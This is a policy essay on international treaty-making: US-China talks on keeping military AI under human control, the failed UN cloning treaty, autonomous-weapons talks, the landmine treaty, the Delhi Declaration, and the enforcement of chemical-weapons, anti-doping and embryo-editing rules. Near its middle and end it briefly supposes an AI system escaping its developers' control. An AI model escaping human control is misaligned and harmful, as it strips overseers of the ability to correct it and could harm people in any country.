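China's account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website, reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It includes no reply from Trump and does not mention military use. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the two countries' relations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks included the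 military understanding.

Official summaries leave things out, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong, but it leaves China free to deny that it promised anything. Joe Biden and Xi had done better in November 2024, when both governments recorded in writing their agreement that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, though that commitment was narrower and also had no means of verification.

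The leaders also disagreed about regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that rules could hamper innovation, and VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Xi sounds more open to an agreement, but he did not offer inspections or a limit on Chinese developers, so he has given up nothing so far.

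Three days before the meeting, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the new rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers and that two Chinese ministries opposed them. According to the Reuters report, the rules cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms had ordered few while trying to build their own. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, notes that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

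Chip controls appeal to Washington mainly because they limit a rival without its consent, but they may also make an agreed limit harder to reach. Beijing would see a treaty that capped training now much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan, as a request to stop while the other side is ahead. And if China builds its own supply of chips, inspectors will have fewer records from foreign factories to use in working out how many it has. However, a country that cannot get enough chips has less to gain from cheating while the shortage lasts. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls give the United States time but no reason to accept limits itself.

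Little had changed by early December. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether a shared danger changes the calculation

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump was willing to talk partly because Trump was confident of the American lead. That confidence also gives Trump little reason to stop. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's decision to compete with China. Lamberth and Scharre consider a complete ban on military AI unworkable, but think states could prohibit some uses if the rule was clear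 and verifiable. They note that states have sometimes found it easier to ban a weapon before their armies depended on it, as with blinding lasers.

More hopeful people, such as Miotti, expect governments to hold back for fear of losing control of their own AI. The cheating condition can include that danger. Suppose a secret project brings its country a benefit of 1 a month but has a monthly chance *r* of a disaster that would do the country harm *D*. The net monthly gain is then 1 − *rD*. If *D* is 1,000, the project is not worthwhile if *r* is above 0.1 per cent, even if nobody would ever detect it. If both governments believed their risk was that high, they would hardly need inspectors.

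Different estimates of *r* would undo this. If one government puts it at 1 per cent and the other at 0.01 per cent, the second still expects to gain 0.9 a month. The first may then decide not to stop alone. Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching. Shared research on how systems fail could bring the two estimates closer together, so it might do more for an agreement than another round of drafting.

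An accident could also push rival states to accept limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes with military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wanted governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or widen a war.

Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both had hoped to ban underground tests too, but these were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union offered only two or three, and the treaty left out underground tests, which continued.

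## When states disagree about what is wrong

The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Inspections were hardly an issue when the United Nations tried to write a treaty on human cloning between 2001 and 2005. Almost every government wanted to forbid the birth of a cloned child, but the treaty failed because they disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for research.

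### The cloning negotiation

To clone an animal, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal she wants to copy. If the egg develops into an embryo, she can use it in two ways. In reproductive cloning, she transfers it to a womb, which is how a Scottish team produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, she removes the embryo's stem cells, which destroys it, and hopes to use them to grow tissue that a patient's body will accept.

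In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty banning only reproductive cloning. The matter seemed urgent because the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori had announced plans to clone a human. That December the General Assembly set up a committee, open to all UN members, to prepare for negotiations. Arsanjani (2006), who worked in the UN's legal office at the time, describes the talks in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* as "intense and emotionally charged with religious and cultural overtones".

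Costa Rica, the United States and many mainly Catholic countries wanted to ban research cloning as well. For people who believe that human life begins at fertilisation, research cloning creates a human being and then kills it. These countries objected that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would appear to approve research cloning. Britain, Belgium, China and Japan, among others, saw the research as a possible source of treatments and would not sign a treaty that made it a crime. Some delegates suggested leaving the definition of "human being" to national law, as the Council of Europe's cloning protocol does, but supporters of the wider ban refused.

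By the autumn of 2003 the Assembly's legal committee, in which every UN member has a vote, had two rival proposals. Forty-five states sponsored a resolution to negotiate a ban on all human cloning, for which Costa Rica had already written a draft treaty. Fourteen states, led by Belgium, sponsored an alternative that would have banned reproductive cloning everywhere and let each state choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Even this was a concession by Britain, which had at first wanted the treaty to leave research entirely to national law. Neither France nor Germany was among the 14 sponsors.

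The committee never voted on either proposal. On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. All 14 sponsors of the Belgian text voted to postpone, and none of the 45 sponsors of the wider ban did. The 14 probably expected to lose a direct vote. A month later the Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

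In 2004 the two camps proposed much the same texts as before. Spain, under a new socialist government, no longer sponsored the wider ban. With agreement unlikely, Italy proposed a declaration instead of a treaty, and a working group finished the text in February 2005. Its main clause asked governments to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life.

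In English, "inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case the clause condemns all cloning. It can also mean "to the extent that", which would let a government permit any cloning it considered compatible with human dignity. The French and Spanish versions use phrases closer to the second meaning. Almost everyone opposed reproductive cloning, but Belgium's amendment to name it in the clause and condemn it outright lost by three votes.

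| Date | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Postpone the debate for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Belgian amendment naming reproductive cloning | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Declaration, in committee | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | Declaration, in the full Assembly | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The official record, the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, gives 84 votes for the declaration in the final vote, though some published accounts give 87. Seven more states, including Russia and Nigeria, said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour. Their votes would have brought the total to 91 of the 191 members, still less than half. Germany and France had started the process, but Germany voted for the declaration and France against it. Britain told the Assembly that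 the text would not affect its support for stem-cell research.

### Why the narrow ban failed

The outcome could have been a narrow treaty, a wide one or no treaty. Governments that wanted to allow research preferred a narrow treaty to no treaty, and no treaty to a wide one. If the governments that wanted a wide ban had also preferred a narrow treaty to no treaty, they could have accepted one as a first step and kept stricter laws at home. Most of them refused, either because they thought a narrow treaty would legitimise the research or because they hoped to win the wider ban later.

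The 2002 draft treaty by Annas and colleagues leaves laboratory research to national law, so in theory both camps could sign it. But dozens of governments at the UN treated a text that did not forbid such research as approving it. A treaty on heritable genome editing could meet the same objection.

Another interpretation is that embryo research was partly an excuse, and that some governments did not want a narrow treaty at all. Arsanjani's account gives this some support. American backing for the wider ban followed the Republican Party's position, and the delegation found it harder to compromise because stem cells had become an issue in the 2004 election. Congress was split in the same way. The House of Representatives passed a complete ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did. The Islamic states also had reasons to delay. Postponement let them avoid taking sides between powerful countries,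 and insisting on consensus strengthened their position in separate talks on nuclear terrorism.

The states that wanted a narrow ban do not look fully committed either. They could have signed a treaty among themselves and invited others to join later, but they did not. Many already had national bans and perhaps saw little to gain from a treaty.

However, ten of the states that sponsored the original 2001 resolution against reproductive cloning, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda, later opposed a ban limited to it, so they can hardly have opposed a narrow treaty from the start. The rival reading therefore fits the United States fairly well but fits these ten states badly. Most supporters of the wider ban probably objected sincerely to embryo research. Their objection was enough to stop a treaty at the UN, but it does not explain why the states that wanted a narrow ban never made a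 treaty of their own.

### UNESCO's attempt

UNESCO reopened the question of a human cloning treaty in 2008. It has two 36-member bioethics committees, one of independent experts and one of government representatives. Langlois, who attended several of their meetings, describes the debates in *The global governance of human cloning* (2017). A working group of the experts recommended a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2008, withdrew the recommendation as premature in 2009, and returned to it in 2010. The American delegation was puzzled to see the idea back. Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were, and one of the experts asked why Germany now thought a treaty premature when it had proposed one nine years earlier.

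In 2011 the working group drafted a statement that called for a binding treaty or a moratorium on reproductive cloning but left research cloning to each country. The experts did not adopt it. Some doubted that the ethical case against reproductive cloning was strong enough, and others saw no point in continuing while governments disagreed. Several members wanted a vote, but the chairman refused because the committee had always worked by consensus.

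Langlois puts much of the blame on procedure. Requiring consensus gave every member a veto, and the public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. She recommends workshops, shared models of national law and a looser idea of consensus. Better procedure might have helped, but later events suggest that procedure was not the main obstacle. In 2015 the experts again called for a binding ban, and the government committee described their recommendations as "pertinent and timely". Nobody began drafting a treaty, and the experts' work programme for 2016 and 2017 did not mention cloning. By then governments disagreed less, but nobody had cloned a child, so they had little reason to hurry.

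### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The General Assembly can adopt a text over the objections of a minority. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for talks on autonomous weapons, works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The convention dates from 1980 and has five protocols, which cover weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its parties agreed on the most recent protocol in 2003.

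Part of the disagreement is moral. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Many campaigners believe a machine should never decide to kill someone, however accurate it is. The United States has argued that more accurate weapons could spare civilians, and other governments hold that the existing laws of war are enough. But several countries that resist a treaty are developing these weapons, so it is hard to separate their principles from their interests.

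The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At a conference in December 2021, they sent the subject back to a group of experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported a Swiss complaint that some countries were misusing the consensus rule. In 2023, according to a United Nations document (2025), the parties told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The experts agreed on a report in September 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

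Pressure for a treaty then grew. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the convention. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria's foreign minister told a meeting in New York on 23 September that the parties must decide in November to begin negotiations. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, submitted a formal proposal to the November conference in Geneva.

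Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. He works for a group that favours a treaty, but his account is detailed. Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, under the text, the parties would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

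On 21 November the parties agreed to a two-year extension. It is slightly stronger than the 2023 instruction because they will now work on an instrument, not just elements of one, and the experts may recommend making it a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But the parties would have to adopt it by consensus, and Russia has given no sign of agreeing.

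The consensus rule also makes it hard to tell how many states object. Russia took most of the blame in Geneva, but RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. None of them had to block the text, because Russia was certain to do so. In the cloning talks, by contrast, recorded votes showed where each government stood.

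### The landmine treaty

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines faced the same rule in the 1990s. In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its protocol on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Countries that wanted a ban negotiated the treaty among themselves and finished it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

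By negotiating without a consensus rule, the states behind the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty quickly gained a clear prohibition. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and its parties have since destroyed more than 50 million. Under a consensus rule, the American request for exceptions could alone have forced them into the text or blocked the treaty. A group of states used the same method for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

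The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which have some of the world's largest armies, have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had kept the weapons that the treaty required them to give up.

Løvold thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to look elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Geneva conference that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months, and the history of the landmine treaty supports her timeline. But that treaty could achieve much of its purpose without the great powers, because most landmine victims were civilians in poorer countries, many of which joined. An autonomous-weapons treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave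 out much of the development it was meant to control. It could still stop its members from buying such weapons and put moral pressure on other states.

States would face the same choice over a cap on training compute. Leaving the consensus forum would achieve even less in that case, because a treaty without the United States and China would hardly limit anything. For heritable genome editing, willing states could protect people in their own clinics but could not stop clinics elsewhere from offering the procedure.

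### The Delhi Declaration

Governments with very different values can all sign a text on AI if it requires little of them. The Delhi Declaration came out of a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel among its supporters. It lists 90 countries in all, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, though press reports at the time counted 88 countries.

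The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and promises to respect national sovereignty. It welcomes shared research, training for workers and wider access to AI, and it "takes note" of several charters and platforms without committing anyone to use them. It never uses the words "risk" or "human rights". In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh traces how the language of these summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley in 2023 to "secure and trusted AI" in Delhi.

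*El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026), a report in the Ecuadorian newspaper Expreso, says that the organisers extended the summit by a day because of disputes over the wording. It adds that about a dozen holdouts, including the United States, signed only after the text made clear that its guidelines were voluntary. No other report confirms this account, but it fits what the American delegation said in public. Expreso also says the declaration requires human oversight of decisions in areas such as justice, health and credit, but the official text contains no such requirement.

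The signatories differ on what AI should be for and what governments should forbid. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, argued that a country gains sovereignty over technology by owning the infrastructure, not by restricting the technology. The European Union wants rules that protect fundamental rights. Its AI Act bans some systems that score people on their social behaviour and restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. China's police use face recognition widely. Many poorer countries care most about access to chips and models, and at the summit Guterres repeated his call for a $3 billion fund to help them.

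If governments ever negotiate binding rules on AI, one of these disputes could block a treaty, as the dispute over embryo research blocked the cloning treaty. Hardly any government says it wants to lose control of its own AI, so a narrow rule against that might attract wide support. Governments disagree more about surveillance, which was a candidate for the Red Lines campaign's list. If European governments insisted on a treaty that covered both, China might reject the whole text.

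Separate protocols would reduce this danger. A state that joins the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has to accept only two of its protocols. An AI treaty could likewise put loss of control in one protocol and surveillance in another. The objection that defeated the narrow cloning ban would also be weaker here. Many governments thought a ban that applied only when a cloned embryo reached the womb would permit everything before that, but a rule about losing control of AI does not imply that mass surveillance is acceptable.

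### Whether rivals need shared values

The Cold War is strong evidence that states can make a treaty without sharing values, despite what the cloning talks might suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion and elections, but in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. They did not need the same moral reasons to agree on what to prevent. Both feared a world with more nuclear powers, and the Soviet government particularly feared a West German bomb.

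States can agree on moral principles without agreeing on the reasons for them. When the UN drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, Brazil wanted it to say that people are made in the image of God. China's delegate replied that his country had other traditions and had not asked to include them. The drafters left God out, and Eleanor Roosevelt, who led the work, later said the wording "left it to each of us to put in our own reason". No state voted against the declaration, though the Soviet bloc abstained. This approach could not work for the cloning treaty, because governments disagreed about which acts to forbid as well as why.

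Five weeks after its divided vote on cloning, the General Assembly adopted a binding treaty against nuclear terrorism by consensus, although its members still had no shared moral outlook and no agreed definition of terrorism. They had a common interest in the treaty because a stolen bomb could kill people in any of their countries. Costa Rica's reason for wanting a cloning treaty was almost entirely moral, since a cloned embryo in a British laboratory did no physical harm to anyone in Costa Rica. Governments that did not share its moral view therefore had little reason to accept such a treaty.

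States that fear the same harm can therefore agree without sharing values. Shared values matter more when the harm stays inside one country or when nobody can check compliance. Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, little could have kept Soviet leaders from making biological weapons except their own reluctance, which was evidently weak.

Most effects of heritable genome editing would stay in the country that allowed it, at least for several generations, and a secret edit is hard to find. A worldwide ban would therefore depend heavily on governments agreeing that the practice is wrong. An AI system that escaped its developers could do damage in any country, so rival governments could agree to prevent that out of self-interest. They would still have to believe that the danger is real, but they disagree about that mainly over facts, so evidence can do more to settle the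 question than it could in the dispute over embryos.

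## Binding companies, clinics and athletes

Treaties bind governments, but companies, clinics and athletes do most of what these treaties are meant to control. To comply, a government therefore has to bind them too, usually through a law with officials to apply it and courts to punish offenders.

### From treaty to courtroom

In 1995 the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. It had made the sarin with chemicals bought through front companies. The Geneva Protocol bound Japan not to use poison gas in war, but no Japanese law prohibited private groups from making sarin. Parliament passed one within weeks of the attack.

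To bind companies and individuals, Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to make the forbidden acts crimes under their own law. That law must also cover a party's own nationals when they act abroad. The OPCW (2025) considers the minimum to be definitions, prohibitions with penalties, controls on scheduled and other toxic chemicals, jurisdiction over acts abroad, and a national authority to run the system.

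In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime punishable by life imprisonment to make or use a chemical weapon. The national authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the authority's work on declarations, licences and inspections. A company that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, for example, reports the amount to the authority, which passes the figure to the OPCW in The Hague. If the OPCW decides to inspect the plant, it notifies the government, which makes the company let the inspectors in. The OPCW cannot prosecute anyone, so if the company has lied, British prosecutors have to bring the case.

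Many parties were slow to pass such laws. According to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), only about a third of them said in 2003, six years after the convention took effect, that their legislation covered all the key areas. By the OPCW's count, 166 of the 193 parties had reported adopting national measures by July 2025. The two figures measure slightly different things, but there has been real improvement. The remaining gap means that a trader who wants to ship ingredients for a weapon can look for a country where doing so is not yet a crime.

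Prosecutors can also apply a law that implements a treaty too broadly. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and front door of a woman who had an affair with her husband. The woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines a chemical weapon as broadly as the treaty does. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, reasoning that Congress had not meant the statute to cover a local assault.

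Chemical companies helped design the system that now regulates them. In the 1980s, journalists and investigators found that Western firms had supplied Iraq's poison gas programme, and the industry wanted to distance itself from the scandal. Officials and company representatives from more than 60 countries met in Canberra in September 1989, and governments ran trial inspections at working plants to see what inspectors needed and what they might learn by accident. The industry's influence shows mainly in the rules for checking compliance, which did not narrow the ban itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on protecting confidential information, sets minimum amounts below which companies need not declare production, and exempts plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives from the declarations on general chemical production.

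### A sports code with a treaty behind it

Anti-doping is the only field in which nearly every government has accepted a binding treaty on human enhancement, and that treaty covers only sport. Anti-doping rules start from the World Anti-Doping Code, a private document first adopted in 2003. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which maintains the Code, is a foundation created under Swiss law in 1999. The Olympic movement and governments each supply half of its board and half of its core budget. The Code binds the sports bodies that sign it. Athletes accept it when they join a federation or enter a competition, so for them it works like a contract.

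A private foundation cannot impose duties on states, as *2005 UNESCO Konvention gegen Doping im Sport* explains, so UNESCO's member states adopted the International Convention against Doping in Sport in October 2005 to support the code. The convention took effect in February 2007. According to Drishti IAS's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2025), it had 192 parties by October 2025, which is almost as many as the treaty banning chemical weapons has.

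Parties to the convention commit themselves to the code's principles, but the text of the code is attached only for information. Two annexes do bind them, one containing WADA's list of prohibited substances and methods and the other the standards for medical exemptions. WADA changes the list every year, and UNESCO notifies the parties. A change takes effect unless two thirds of them object within 45 days, and a party that objects alone can opt out. The Novichok amendment to the chemical schedules, by comparison, took more than 19 months. States have in effect let a private body rewrite part of a treaty, which they would be much less likely to allow for weapons or AI chips.

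The two annexes also contain a working boundary between treatment and enhancement, which negotiators on genome editing have not found. WADA can prohibit a substance that meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, can harm health, or violates the code's "spirit of sport". A medical panel can exempt an athlete from a prohibition only if she has a diagnosed condition and no reasonable permitted alternative, and the drug is not expected to do more than return her to her normal health. Panels argue about hard cases, but they have an individual patient, her records and a limited purpose. They don't have to decide whether a student who takes the same drug before an exam is ill, because the convention does not apply to him.

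Several bodies share the work of enforcement:

- National anti-doping agencies, international federations and event organisers choose whom to test and collect the samples. The best athletes must name an hour each day when a tester can find them, and three failures in 12 months count as a violation.
- Laboratories that WADA has accredited analyse the samples without knowing whose they are.
- The federation or national agency brings the case before a disciplinary panel. A first deliberate offence usually means a four-year ban.
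- The Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Lausanne, hears appeals in international cases.
- WADA audits the agencies and laboratories, and can appeal against decisions it thinks too lenient.

The convention requires governments to do things that sports bodies cannot: restrict trafficking in prohibited drugs, help testers do their work, and withhold public money from athletes serving bans. Some governments go further. America's Rodchenkov Act of 2020 allows up to ten years in prison for people who run international doping schemes, though not for the athletes. The first person charged under it, a Texas therapist named Eric Lira who had supplied drugs to Olympic sprinters, was sentenced to three months in prison in 2024.

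Testing still catches only a small share of users. Suppose a drug leaves an athlete detectable on 30 days of the year, and testers come on days chosen at random. With *n* tests a year, the chance that at least one falls on a detectable day is:

1 − (335 / 365)ⁿ

Three tests give a 23 per cent chance of catching the athlete, and 12 tests give 64 per cent. Athletes who take small doses in the evening can shorten the detectable period to hours. WADA has responded with the biological passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over years that is used to detect unnatural changes. In an anonymous survey at the 2011 world athletics championships, published by Rolf Ulrich and colleagues in 2018, about 44 per cent of athletes indicated that they had doped in the previous year. Some may have misunderstood the complicated questionnaire, so the true share may be lower, but laboratories usually find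 a violation in only 1 or 2 per cent of samples.

### Russia

The treaty did not stop a government from running the doping itself. Russia had joined it before hosting the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Grigory Rodchenkov, who directed the anti-doping laboratory there, told the New York Times in 2016 that his staff had passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the wall at night. He said security service officers had opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles so that the urine could be replaced with clean urine. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had benefited from a wider cover-up. The Russian government denied that the state had organised it.

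WADA had accredited Rodchenkov's laboratory and relied on the Russian national agency to collect samples, assuming that both were independent of the government. The doping scheme became public only because insiders talked, as with the Soviet biological programme. Countries would repeat WADA's assumption in an AI treaty if they let each government inspect its own leading company.

The UNESCO convention set no penalty for parties that broke it, and UNESCO did not begin evaluating it until the convention's tenth year (UNESCO, 2017). Sports bodies therefore had to punish Russia. WADA recommended excluding the Russian team from the 2016 Olympics in Rio, but the International Olympic Committee let each sport's federation decide, and more than 270 Russians competed. Moscow later handed over laboratory data, which WADA found had been altered, and WADA banned the Russian flag and anthem from major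 events for four years. The Court of Arbitration for Sport halved the ban in December 2020. Many Russian athletes competed throughout as neutrals or under the initials of their Olympic committee. The penalties embarrassed the state and excluded some athletes, but officials faced no loss comparable to the one they could impose on a sprinter.

### The Enhanced Games

Unlike Russia, which cheated within the anti-doping system, the organisers of the Enhanced Games stayed outside it. On 24 May 2026 in Las Vegas, 42 athletes competed in sprinting, swimming and weightlifting events that allowed drugs approved by the American regulator. The organisers said that 38 of them had used such drugs, but did not publish the doses (Oetiker, 2026, *Enhanced Games end with only one new world record*). Peter Thiel and Donald Trump Jr were among the backers.

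The Enhanced Games were an unimpressive demonstration of enhancement. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev won a $1 million bonus by swimming 50 metres in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the world record, but he wore a high-tech suit of a kind that swimming's authorities have banned. Fred Kerley won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, slower than his personal best of 9.76 (Mata, 2026, *Enhanced Games 2026*). Kerley and the winner of the women's sprint both said they had taken no drugs. The results gave little support to the organisers' promise of broken records, though one evening with small fields and no control group does not show that the drugs fail.

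The event was a better test of the treaty. The United States is a party to the UNESCO convention, yet the event broke no rule that could have stopped it. The organisers had not signed WADA's code, and doctors in the United States may prescribe many approved drugs for purposes the regulator has not reviewed. The convention asks governments to restrict prohibited drugs in sport only "where appropriate", which gives them wide discretion.

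Recognised sports bodies can respond by excluding people. In June 2025 World Aquatics, which governs international swimming, made anyone who takes part in or supports events like the Enhanced Games ineligible for its own events. The company behind the Enhanced Games sued World Aquatics, WADA and USA Swimming for $800 million, and an American judge dismissed the claim that November. Exclusion deters only athletes who have something to lose. Kerley was already provisionally suspended over missed tests when he signed up, and first place in each event paid $250,000, five times what World Athletics paid an Olympic champion in 2024. *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026) reports the American swimmer's claim that eight members of the national team had asked him how to enter the next games.

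Enhanced Group's business extends beyond races. Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026) describes a plan to sell performance enhancers online under medical supervision. The company's shares trade in New York, and in November 2026 it announced that it was buying about 77 per cent of DEAG, a German concert promoter. Travis Tygart, the head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, accused the organisers of profiting at the expense of children who will think they need drugs to succeed. Customers who use the products at home are neither athletes nor competitors under the code, so the anti-doping treaty does not protect them. Governments that want to limit enhancement among the general public will have to use the law on medicines.

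### He Jiankui

China had no treaty obligation on heritable genome editing when He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins in 2018. He was a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen who had founded gene-sequencing companies. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, created embryos by in vitro fertilisation, and injected them with Cas9 to disable the CCR5 gene. The editing was unnecessary for preventing infection, because washing the sperm before fertilisation does that. Neither twin received the variant that protects some Europeans from HIV, and one apparently kept a working copy of the gene. A second woman gave birth to a third edited child in 2019.

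Chinese rules had forbidden heritable gene editing since 2003. The health ministry barred fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of sperm, eggs or embryos for reproduction, and research guidelines forbade implanting embryos used in research. These were administrative rules, so a clinic that broke them might lose its licence or pay a fine, but heritable editing was not a crime.

Prosecutors charged He Jiankui and two colleagues with practising medicine illegally, since none of them was a licensed doctor. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. His colleagues Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou received two years in prison and a suspended sentence of 18 months, respectively. A licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing would probably have escaped this charge.

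China quickly closed that gap with an amendment to its criminal law, in force since March 2021, that makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The penalty is up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to seven in especially serious ones. Editing embryos in the laboratory remains legal under ethical rules. The ban on implantation is much like the one in Article 1 of the 2002 draft treaty, but China adopted it without joining any treaty. It did so in response to public outrage at home and abroad, after three children had been born from edited embryos.

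### Clinics and start-ups on the move

A national ban does not cover a clinic in another country, and fertility treatment is easy to move abroad. In 2015 the New York doctor John Zhang used mitochondrial donation for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. The American regulator had not approved the procedure. His team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where, he said later, "there are no rules". In 2017, when the boy was more than a year old, the regulator told Zhang to stop advertising the technique.

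Several American start-ups want to sell embryo editing. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2025 that one of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. Its co-founder, Lucas Harrington, said the company would study whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease, and would publish its results even if they were negative. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, also described its purpose as preventing serious genetic disease. Bootstrap Bio has been more open about enhancement, and its founders have expressed interest in giving children better traits as well as fewer illnesses.

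The first two companies' stated aims fall on the medical side of the line, but the Oviedo Convention would forbid all three to start a pregnancy. In most US states, private companies may edit embryos in the laboratory, but the budget rule bars the regulator from considering an application to start a pregnancy with them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates because the rules there were looser. The company denied that it was hurrying to produce a baby. Anyone with enough money can do the research legally in the United States and then use a clinic in a country with looser rules.

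The chemical convention obliges parties to punish their own nationals wherever they act. A treaty on heritable editing could require the same for doctors and company directors. Italy already takes this approach to surrogacy. In October 2024 its parliament made it a crime for Italians to use surrogacy abroad, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €1 million.

Such laws are hard to enforce against parents. The evidence is in a foreign clinic, and jailing the parents harms the child the law was meant to protect. Targeting those who sell the service would be more sensible. They advertise, raise capital and employ scientists who want to work in other countries afterwards, so a home government can reach them even when the clinic is abroad. The 2002 draft already requires criminal laws, but it does not expressly require them to cover a party's citizens abroad, and a revised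 version should.

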